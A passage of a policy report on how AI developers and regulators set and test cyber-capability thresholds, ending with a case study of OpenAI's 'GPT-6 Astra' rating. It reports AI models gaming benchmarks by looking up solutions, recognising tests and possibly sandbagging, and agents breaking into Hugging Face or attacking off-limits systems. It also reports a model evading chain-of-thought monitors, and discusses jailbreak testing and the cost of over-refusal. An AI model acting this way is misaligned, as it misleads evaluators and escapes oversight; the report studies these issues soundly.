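If the limit is too strict or staff overestimate the risk, the company needlessly withholds a useful tool. If the limit is too loose or staff underestimate the risk, people suffer an attack that the company could have prevented. Someone has to decide which mistake is worse and by how much.

Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger safety margin where the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. On that basis, the margin should be larger for cyberattacks that could kill people, for example by making a hospital's systems fail, than for those that destroy files a company can restore from a backup or steal money an insurer can replace. By the same reasoning, it should be larger for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

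Some regulators are also more cautious about large accidents than the expected number of deaths would justify. Under the Dutch nuclear limit, an accident that kills 10 people may have a yearly probability of at most 1 in 100,000. For 100 deaths the limit is 1 in 10 million, and for 1,000 it is 1 in a billion. Each tenfold increase in deaths lowers the permitted probability a hundredfold. Under the same rule, a developer that accepts a 1% chance of a $500 million attack could accept only a 0.01% chance of a $5 billion attack. A rule that kept the expected loss constant would allow 0.1%.

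### Developers and their rivals

Developers currently set the acceptable level of risk themselves. They know their models best, but most of the damage from a cyberattack falls on other people, so a company has little incentive to set its limit as low as the public would like. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to define a risk tolerance. The Frontier Model Forum also writes that the final decision about acceptable risks and benefits calls for inclusive public discussion.

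Competition makes the problem worse. Several companies have reserved the right to relax their requirements if a rival doesn't match them. The Frontier Model Forum described three such clauses as they stood in mid-2025:

| Company | When it may relax its requirements | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival has verifiably released a similarly capable system without comparable safeguards | It must rigorously confirm that overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival |
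| Google | Other developers haven't adopted similar measures, or its model is no more capable than widely available ones with no demonstrated link to severe risks | None listed |
| Anthropic | A rival has passed a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | It must stay more conservative than the rival and argue for regulation |

The case for such clauses is strongest when criminals can already download an equally capable model, because one company's restraint then achieves little. But a promise to stay more protective than the rival sets only a weak minimum. A company whose safeguards remove 90% of the risk could let that fall to 55% if a rival removes only 50%, and a third company could then cite both to justify weakening its own. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would prevent this if the company could apply it reliably. But the company would have to show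 that a change in safeguards leaves the total risk roughly where it was, which requires the same kind of estimate that makes explicit tolerances hard to use.

Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that if companies take into account the systems they expect rivals to release, each may act recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. Raman and colleagues similarly argue that existing unmitigated risk in a field does not justify adding more.

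The earlier clause let Anthropic lower the safeguards it required. In February 2026, the company went further and dropped its pledge to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The reason given in Semafor's headline is partly sound, since a careful developer's rivals may continue if it pauses. But if every company reasons this way, none would pause in a close race, because none has a significant lead. This would be true even if they all thought their safeguards inadequate and would gladly have stopped together. The pledge therefore gives the least protection when competition is most intense. A rule that bound every developer would remove the dilemma, which is the best argument for leaving the decision to regulators.

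### What regulators require

The European Union comes closest to requiring reasons for a threshold. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the independent experts who led the drafting call the code a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, was a vice-chair.

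A company that signs the code must write a safety framework containing, among other things:

- a description and justification of its criteria for accepting risk, including its risk tiers
- an outline of the safeguards it would need at each tier
- an estimate, with its assumptions, of when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far
- an account of whether and how governments and other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed

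Before a company puts a model on the market, it must identify and analyse the risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that the company must also allow a safety margin for gaps in its tests and for the chance that users will get around the safeguards. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists four risks that every signatory must assess: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

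CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code lets companies choose the acceptable level themselves but requires them to define measurable tiers beforehand, so they can't adjust their tolerance to suit a release. This requirement addresses the worry about motivated reasoning but leaves open whether it is legitimate for companies to choose the level. Two signatories could accept very different chances of the same attack, provided that each explained why.

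American state laws define the size of the harm instead. California's SB 53, which was enacted in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, applies to a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Jackson and colleagues say it requires developers to specify measurable thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards. This overstates the duty, which is to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

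The California definition is also narrower for cyberattacks than one would expect from the figures, because it covers only attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It would seem to exclude a break-in where a criminal directs the model through each stage, however large the damage, although most company thresholds are about that kind of help.

New York's RAISE Act has a similar structure. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the June figures may not be final. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

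These amounts are also choices that people could dispute. Britain's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites, classifies an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. An attack costing $2 billion would meet California's threshold for a catastrophe but fall well short of Britain's.

### Berkeley's recommendations

Raman and colleagues argue that industry shouldn't set risk tolerances alone. Appetites for risk differ between sectors and countries, and a rich country could absorb infrastructure damage that might be catastrophic in a poorer one. They cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set thresholds for intolerable risk. In the same survey, 97% of respondents thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment as soon as a model crossed such a threshold.

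Under this proposal, governments would decide how much harm of each kind is too much, after consulting experts and the communities likely to be affected. Developers would then have to present evidence that their models stay within those limits, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove that a model was dangerous. This requires public bodies with enough expertise to recognize when a well-presented case is unsound.

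The researchers want thresholds that are "good, not perfect". Since precise estimates may be years away, they advise acting on a "substantial" increase in risk, before it becomes severe. For models that anyone will be able to download, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert. They would also set some thresholds without counting safeguards, because users can often get around them. But they don't want companies to treat every detectable improvement as intolerable, because that would discourage careful testing.

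A model reaches Raman and colleagues' threshold for cyberattacks if it has sufficient expertise and ingenuity to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, or if it changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can keep up. The comparison with defence is valuable because most company definitions leave it out. But "sufficient expertise" and "highly sophisticated" are as open to interpretation as the companies' own wording, and the threshold includes no probability. They acknowledge that their thresholds would ideally include an explicit tolerance and estimates of likelihood.

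### What a full justification would contain

Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a memo from the University of Oxford and partner organisations, compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for risk management. The standards require an organisation to explain how it defines and measures likelihood and consequences. The companies' policies mostly left the reasons for their thresholds implicit. It was also unclear whether a given tier meant the same amount of risk in cyber as in biology. (Several of the memo's authors work at SaferAI, so it isn't fully independent of that group's own assessments.)

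Anthropic was among the most explicit, explaining that it had loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. This explains why Anthropic has a series of levels with increasingly strict precautions, but not why a level starts at one degree of hacking skill rather than another.

Taken together, the Oxford memo and the work of Koessler and colleagues suggest what a complete justification for a cyber threshold would need. The closest published examples come from the policies as they stood in 2025:

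| Part of the justification | Closest published example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of harm | xAI: more than 100 deaths or $1 billion | The probability it would accept |
| Attacker and degree of help | Magic: a tenfold cut in an expert's costs | Why tenfold |
| Baseline | Anthropic: a fixed date, 2023 | A cyber threshold to apply it to |
| Link from capability to harm | Meta: outcomes, scenarios and the abilities they need | The likelihood of each scenario |
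| Weighing of benefits and costs | Anthropic: defenders' use may make stricter safeguards unnecessary | Any estimate of either |
| Treatment of uncertainty | None found | How far below the danger point the threshold lies |
| Who decided, and who was consulted | Several companies name the responsible staff and consult experts | A say for those who would bear the losses |

No policy published in that period had most of these parts for its cyber threshold. The most important missing part is the acceptable probability of harm, which SaferAI's review found in none of the policies. Without it, a policy can use the other parts to explain why a capability is worrying, but can't show that the threshold is set at the right level.

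Some companies may have better reasons than they have published. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that staff may weigh uncertainty without recording it in the policy. Under the EU code, signatories must give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it. The office can therefore compare several companies' justifications, which outsiders cannot do from the published policies.

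## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

After a company has set and justified a threshold, someone has to decide whether a particular model has crossed it. Suppose a developer had set its threshold at a 50% success rate on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network. Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. Ten attempts are too few to show whether its true success rate was above or below 50%.

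### The burden of proof

When evidence is limited, often no one has shown either that a model crosses the threshold or that it doesn't. The decision then depends on which of these the company requires testers to show. It can add safeguards only after testers have shown that the model crosses the threshold, or it can add them unless testers have shown that it doesn't.

Three successes in ten runs are compatible with any true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so they don't show whether the model has crossed a threshold of 20% or one of 50%. The decision would be the same under either threshold, but it would reverse if the burden of proof changed from showing that the rate is below the threshold to showing that it is above. If the model had succeeded in 300 of 1,000 runs, the range would narrow to 27–33%, and the decision would depend on which of the two thresholds the developer had chosen.

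Where the burden should fall depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the line, F the cost of adding safeguards needlessly, and M the cost of leaving them off a dangerous model. Adding them is the cheaper choice when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

With invented figures of $20 million for F and $180 million for M, the company should act once p exceeds 10%, even though the model is probably harmless at that point. If the company would bear only $20 million of the $180 million and ignored everyone else's losses, it would wait until p exceeded 50%.

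The mistakes also differ in how easily a company can correct them. Customers complain about needless refusals, and the company can correct those quickly. But it may not discover that safeguards were missing until after an attack.

These are reasons to make the developer show that a model is below the threshold. But according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests generally can't rule out that a model has a given harmful capability. If developers had to prove its absence beyond doubt, almost every capable model would count as dangerous. So a workable rule has to specify how much evidence is enough, such as a 95% upper bound below the threshold in a test with a stated budget and set of tools.

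### What ten runs can show

If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. A model that succeeds in about 26% of attempts would still fail all ten runs 5% of the time, so ten failures can't exclude a success rate that high.

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% range runs from about 7% to about 65%. If the true rate were about 7%, three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were about 65%, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The same method gives the other ranges in the table below, except where a model failed or succeeded every time, for which the table gives a one-sided 95% bound.

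| Result | Compatible true success rates |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Up to 26% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | At least 78% |
| 0 of 59 | Up to 5% |

Testers need 59 straight failures to show that the success rate is below about 5%. With AISI's budget of 100 million tokens per run, that could take up to 5.9 billion tokens for a single task.

Low rates matter because an attacker can try again. Someone using a model with a 26% success rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. At 5%, the chance is still 40%. (In a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders, which would lower these figures.)

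Repeating one task also doesn't show how a model would perform on other tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* warns that its estimates for long tasks rely on only six tasks of eight hours or more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), government testers from Britain, the EU and Australia ran two open models ten times on each task. They analysed the results with a multilevel Bayesian model, a statistical method that can account for variation both between runs and between tasks. This gives a range that reflects the uncertainty better than pooling all the runs as if they came from one task.

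### Errors that more runs don't fix

Repeating a faulty test makes its result more precise without removing the error. Some faults lower the score and others raise it, so testers can't correct for them all by adding a fixed allowance.

One common fault is weak elicitation, where testers make too little effort to bring out a model's full capability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that in many evaluations, tool-use errors account for more than 50% of failed tasks. A model that fails because it typed a command in the wrong format may still be capable of the break-in, and an attacker who fixes the interface will get more out of it than the testers did. The usual remedy is to read the logs, sort the failures by cause, fix those caused by the set-up and run the test again.

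Contamination has the opposite effect. In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, searched its old test logs for cheating and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 had solved some Cybench challenges by looking up published solutions online. There were only four such cases, but each of Cybench's 40 tasks is worth 2.5 percentage points of a model's score. On another benchmark, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a particular flaw. It sent the server an endless stream of random data instead, and the scoring program counted this as a success.

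Both results overstate the skill that the test was meant to measure. They are still some cause for concern, because an attacker who wants a server offline doesn't care how the model does it. Evaluators can cut off internet access and write new tasks, but they also need to check what the model did. CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it gave AI reviewers a list of known cheating methods for each benchmark and had humans confirm the successful cases.

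A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Needham and colleagues reported such recognition in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025), and a benchmark for the problem, *EvalDetectBench*, followed in 2026. Testers can make their scenarios more like real use and search the logs for signs that the model suspected a test, but finding none doesn't prove that it suspected nothing. A model could even underperform on purpose, in which case its score would understate its ability.

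A test result can depend as much on the token budget as on the model. AISI caps its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. A fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. AISI found that no model could complete one long task, The Last Ones, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed under a 10-million-token cap, including those that could finish with more. Models needed more than 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

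Testers can detect this error by running the same tasks at several budgets to see whether the score is still rising, or by counting how many failed runs used their whole budget. *ExploitBench* (2026) applied the second check and found that such runs did not dominate the failures, so a larger budget would probably not have changed its results much. The budget in a threshold should also suit the attacker that the threshold describes, since a state agency can afford far more tokens than a lone criminal.

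The choice of supporting software needs the same care. *ExploitBench* treats the effect of this software as something to measure separately. Mythos Preview reached the benchmark's highest level on 18 of 41 software flaws without any extra software from its developer, so an attacker with better supporting software might do better.

Finally, a result can go out of date as the developer improves the model. In May 2026, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The table's ranges for 3 and 6 successes overlap so much that this improvement alone could be chance. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A threshold decision therefore applies to one version with one set of tools, and the developer needs to test again when either changes.

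### Safety margins

A developer can allow for all these errors by acting while a model is still below the level the developer considers dangerous. The margin below that level has to cover possible measurement error and the progress that models make before the next test.

For the second part, suppose the danger point is a model that can reliably complete eight-hour hacking tasks. Suppose also that the length of task the developer's models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, AISI's estimate from February 2026. Between tests six months apart, that length would grow by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4. The developer should then act when its models can complete tasks of 8 ÷ 2.4, or about 3.3, hours. If it tested every month, it could wait until the length reached about 6.9 hours.

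Frequent testing therefore lets a developer set a less restrictive line. But the calculation depends on the trend continuing. A developer that had relied on the February estimate would have set too small a margin, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend.

### Yellow and red lines

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Chinese research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses two levels. A "yellow line" gives early warning, and a "red line" marks an intolerable outcome. Below the yellow line, a developer can deploy the model routinely while continuing to monitor it. Between the lines, it must strengthen safeguards and control deployment. Above the red line, it must suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk.

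The lab proposed two yellow lines for cyberattacks. The first concerns help for human attackers, and a model crosses it by solving more than 40% of Cybench. The second concerns attacks by the model alone, and a model crosses it by scoring more than 50% on PACEbench. Its tasks include single flaws, networks that mix vulnerable and secure machines, a chained attack and targets behind firewalls.

In tests of 18 models in mid-2025, DeepSeek-R1 had the best Cybench score, 25%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best PACEbench score, 41.7%. The lab states in its abstract that no model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. Later in the report, the researchers write that they can't rule out that frontier models have crossed it, and they recommend stronger safeguards for models near the line. These statements are compatible because tests can find no crossing without ruling one out.

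The researchers had good reason to be cautious. They ran each Cybench task once and stopped after 30 messages, which is a light test of what a model can do. Even in a more thorough test, solving 10 of 40 tasks would be compatible with a true success rate of roughly 13–41% if the tasks were a random sample of similar ones, and the top of that range is just above the threshold.

The PACEbench yellow line also depends on how the lab weighted the tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score corresponds to six of the nine single flaws, one of three mixed networks and the weaker of two firewalls. Solving the other three single flaws would have raised its score to 51.7%, above the yellow line, although the model would still have failed the chained attack. A line that can be crossed this way may be suitable for an early warning, but it would be a poor definition of a dangerous attacker.

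The lab set no score for the red line because it found existing benchmarks too narrow and unrealistic to show whether a model could cause real-world destruction. It wanted cybersecurity professionals to make the final judgement, so the decision to suspend a model depends on expert opinion. The line with the clearest number triggers a milder response.

The February 2026 update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a top PACEbench score of 33.5%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, followed by 28% for GPT-5.2. The top score is lower than in 2025, but the two years' scores aren't comparable because the lab had expanded the benchmark to 32 environments and changed the weights. A model would now need considerably more skill to reach a yellow line left at 50%.

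The update is also inconsistent about defended targets. According to the text, no model got past an up-to-date firewall, but the results table shows three models with one success in three. If the text is right, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score falls to about 27%. Either way, no model completed the full attack chain, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the models could not yet carry out attacks through complex networks.

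That conclusion was outdated two months later, when Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step range. In November, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) described models carrying out multistep attacks on ranges without active defences, but not yet whole attacks on well-defended targets. AISI's Zero Energy results in December narrowed this gap but did not close it, because no one was defending that network either.

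### Acting because nobody can rule it out

In precautionary classification, a developer treats a model as if it had crossed a threshold because the developer can't show that it hasn't. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2025 that they couldn't rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities. OpenAI used the same reasoning for GPT-6 Astra in August 2026.

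The rule protects the public while testers gather better evidence. It also removes an incentive to test badly, because a weak test no longer helps a developer avoid safeguards.

Unnecessary safeguards mainly burden people doing legitimate work. Suppose a model receives 100,000 security-related requests a month and 1% are malicious. A filter that stops 90% of the malicious requests and 5% of the legitimate ones would block 900 requests from attackers and 4,950 from legitimate users. If the model lacks the dangerous capability, blocking the 900 achieves very little, and defenders lose the 4,950 for nothing. Refusals did hinder legitimate work in RAND's trial, which was an authorised exercise.

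A precautionary classification can also become permanent by default. If tests can never rule a capability out, the developer never has grounds to remove the safeguards. It could avoid this by stating in advance which results would lead it to lift the classification and setting a deadline for running the tests. It should also publish its estimate of how likely the model is to have crossed the threshold, because "cannot rule out" can describe a model with a 5% or a 95% chance.

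### When the developer is the judge

Critics object that a developer can reinterpret its own threshold when crossing it would delay a launch. It could decide that a target wasn't "hardened", that a successful run was a fluke, or that the model had too much help. Even if it accepts that the model crossed the threshold, it still has to judge the safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. The companies also revise their thresholds periodically, which lets them learn from new evidence but also lets them change a threshold that has become inconvenient.

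One option is to have outside evaluators judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Raman and colleagues want thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. The joint exercise by Britain, the EU and Australia shows how evaluators could check this, because the three teams used the same number of runs, token limit and tools. An outside team has less reason than the developer to want the model to pass, but it can make the same technical mistakes. It also usually depends on the developer for access before release, and may receive an older version than the one customers will use.

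A developer can also set the rules of the test before it sees the results. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative even where the numbers are uncertain, so that people can tell when a model is approaching one. Cyber tests saturate too quickly for a developer to keep the same tasks for long, but it can keep the same procedure: how many runs to do, with what budget, what counts as cheating, and which end of the range to compare with the threshold. It can then replace the tasks, but only before it tests the next model. Shanghai AI Lab had sound reasons to make PACEbench harder, but a developer that did so after a bad result could bring an unchanged model back under the yellow line.

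Both of these checks are more useful when developers publish their reasoning. A statement that a model "did not reach the threshold" could mean that it failed 59 runs with a large budget or three runs with a small one. Readers need to know the number of attempts, the budget and the causes of failure. They also need the developer to say whether it has shown that the model crosses the threshold, shown that the model doesn't, or shown neither. Developers can reasonably withhold some transcripts, because a record of a successful attack can help other attackers. They could give those transcripts to an outside evaluator and publish the evaluator's verdict, including any disagreement.

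## How OpenAI applied its Critical cyber threshold in 2026

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The company published many of its test results and some of its reasoning, so outsiders can follow much of the decision, from the first warning to the terms of release.

### From the first warning to release

In February 2026, OpenAI took the precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity. It was the first model OpenAI deployed at that level. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release, while a Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

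On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection of the model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI also told the White House it would delay the release.

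Part of that summer's slowdown resulted from a separate incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test with the usual safeguards switched off. The incident did not involve Astra, but it led OpenAI to pause some training of its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

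The incident had already led OpenAI to monitor training and test runs in which its strongest models used tools. After the August finding, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. If the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

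On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The rollout began two days later, but only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders through Daybreak, its programme for security professionals. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and covers work such as code review and finding flaws. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for authorised security testing.

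### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI's summary of what Astra can do closely follows the first part of the company's Critical definition, which covers developing working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human intervention.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weak evidence of that ability. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model receives a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, so it doesn't have to discover the flaws itself. The score also combines five attempts at each flaw and gives full credit if any of them runs code of the attacker's choice, so Astra could score 100% even if many of its attempts failed.

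OpenAI suspected that some of the score came from memory. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the intended flaw, so it exploited a different published flaw from memory. The company then built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two zero-days, which it could not have recalled from published work, and used them in its exploits.

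Two other tests reduced the role of memory. In SRE-Bench, models must figure out how programs work without seeing their source code. Its 262 tasks come from 19 privately developed programs. Given four attempts at each task, Astra solved 99.2%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Sandbox Bench, an internal set of 22 challenges based almost entirely on zero-days, Astra solved 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

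The most relevant evidence came from tests on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. OpenAI's experts supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but could not give Astra ideas or steer its research. Astra had the source code and web access, and could split the work among up to 64 copies of itself.

| Target | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, test build | Escaped the browser's protections and ran code on the computer | 29 hours |
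| Browser, official release | Adapted the exploit and succeeded again | 12 more hours |
| Hardened operating system | Went from an ordinary account to full control | Within 12 hours |

The experts found that the browser build used in the first test lacked some of the official release's protections, which made the result less impressive than it looked. They told Astra to try the official release, and it succeeded there too.

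Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the FrontierCyber suite, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

### Matching results to a definition without numbers

OpenAI could not use a test score to determine whether Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. Its Preparedness Framework describes "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance to signal that a model may have reached a capability level. The system card gives several for biology but none for cybersecurity. One of the biology thresholds is 31% on a set of virology questions, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored about 56%.

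The rating therefore depended on how OpenAI interpreted its definition. The phrase "without human intervention" fits the expert-led tests fairly well. People chose the targets and redirected Astra to the official browser, but they didn't help it find or exploit flaws.

The requirement of "many hardened real-world critical systems" is harder to satisfy. OpenAI's experts had tested two hardened products in depth. Irregular's results covered a wider range of products, but none of the successes was against a fully hardened target. The two sets of results are compatible if Irregular's standard for "fully hardened" was stricter, or if Astra had less time or computation in Irregular's tests. Without a definition of "hardened", readers can't tell which explanation is right.

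OpenAI could have cited Irregular's findings to keep Astra at High. It instead chose the interpretation that brought more work and tighter restrictions, which makes its judgement more credible. The choice was also sensible, because a model that can break into a current browser and a hardened operating system is dangerous even if it fails against other targets.

OpenAI still made the decision itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and then the chief executive or a designee decides. Company leadership appoints the panel's members and can act without its advice. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside testers supplied evidence, but the framework gives them no vote on the rating or the release.

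### How strong the safeguards were

OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards for two dangers: people who misuse the model, and harmful actions that nobody asked the model to take. The main published results for cybersecurity are:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused in cyber jailbreak tests | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Tests in which the model tried to attack off-limits systems | 56% | 0% |
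| Exploit-writing tasks completed, ordinary access | 5% | 2.4% |
| Exploit-writing tasks completed, Daybreak Blue | 90% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks for defenders completed, ordinary access | 8% | 7.4% |
| Simulated attacks for defenders completed, Daybreak Blue | 66% | 76.9% |

The jailbreak comparison exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI used other AI models to write prompts that would get past the refusals of its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. A fairer comparison would also include prompts designed to defeat Astra. But half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which is some evidence that the new refusals work against unfamiliar attacks.

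The 91.5% figure (95% range: 88.4% to 94.4%) also covers only the model's own refusals. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. In ordinary use, separate classifiers check for dangerous content and can block an answer, and OpenAI can restrict or close an account after repeated attempts. These safeguards should make misuse considerably harder.

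OpenAI also tested the model and its other safeguards together. It ran automated searches for new jailbreaks, found some that produced help with exploits, and added protections against them. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for seriousness, which required a jailbreak to unlock forbidden behaviour without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's internal attackers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, which may explain why they found more than the outside firms did.

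To test for the second danger, OpenAI ran a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident that placed tempting but forbidden targets around very difficult hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a warning to the card that finding no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other situations.

Results on monitoring got worse. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told it to hide its intentions, it could sometimes evade those monitors. Monitors that also saw its actions usually did much better, but Astra occasionally evaded them too. OpenAI writes that it won't accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are well aligned, but it does not publish the limit.

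### No published pass mark

The framework requires OpenAI to choose a way to measure how well each safeguard works and an "efficacy threshold" the safeguard has to reach. An internal Safeguards Report should then assess the risk that remains.

The system card, a public summary of that report, doesn't include a required refusal rate or an estimate of residual risk. OpenAI may have had both internally, since it withheld some details that could help attackers. But nobody outside the company can tell whether a refusal rate of 85% would have stopped the launch. Publishing a required minimum for the whole system before the tests would have made this clear without revealing how to defeat the safeguards.

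OpenAI acknowledges that there are probably some jailbreaks that work across many requests, and that a monitor may miss a harmful action or respond too late. It concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it gives no probability.

Compared with SaferAI's scheme, the case had most of the parts but lacked the numbers that would connect them:

| Part of the scheme | What OpenAI had | What was missing |
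|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | A definition of severe harm | An acceptable probability |
| Risk model | Two sources of danger and three catastrophe scenarios | The likelihood of each scenario |
| Key risk indicators | Six automated tests, expert-led tests and Irregular's tests | Little |
| Indicator threshold | A description of Critical capabilities | Scores or a rule for combining the results |
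| Key control indicators | Refusal rates, jailbreak searches and monitor tests | Published minimum levels |
| Residual risk | A judgement that it was low enough | An estimate |

The three scenarios were a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of international financial systems costing billions of dollars. OpenAI considered how far Astra would reduce the skill, time and money such attacks require. Analysts could start building a quantitative risk model from these scenarios by estimating how many attackers would try and how often they would succeed.

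The rule for stopping was also incomplete. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it while the April 2025 version was still in force. As of mid-November, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite that Axios reported in August.

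OpenAI let some training and testing of Astra continue in August under the stricter controls. It formally rated the model Critical only on 1 September, when it also declared the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI arguably met the rule by deciding on stronger controls at the start of August, but a stricter interpretation is that development should have stopped until it had defined the complete standard. The public can't judge which interpretation is right, because OpenAI hasn't published a Critical standard to compare its safeguards with.

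### What the threshold changed

Twenty-seven days passed between the first announcement and the start of the release. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but the original release date isn't public, so the length of the delay is unknown. The Hugging Face incident would have caused some of the delay anyway.

Comparing Astra with two smaller models in the same family helps show what the Critical rating added. On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it treated as High and gave the safeguards it had already designed for the GPT-5.6 models. For Astra, it had added a system that, with some exceptions, monitors the model's reasoning and actions whenever customers use it with tools, and can stop a task in progress. It had also restricted Astra inside the company before employees could use it widely.

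OpenAI can restrict access to a model without rating it Critical. GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model, was rated High and was available only through Daybreak Red. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, is rated Critical. CNA, a Singaporean news organisation, reports that OpenAI gave it to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November and planned to give it to other approved customers in that tier over the following weeks. On the same day, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Cyber to everyone in the tier. The model with the higher rating had a slower rollout, but to the same kind of customer.

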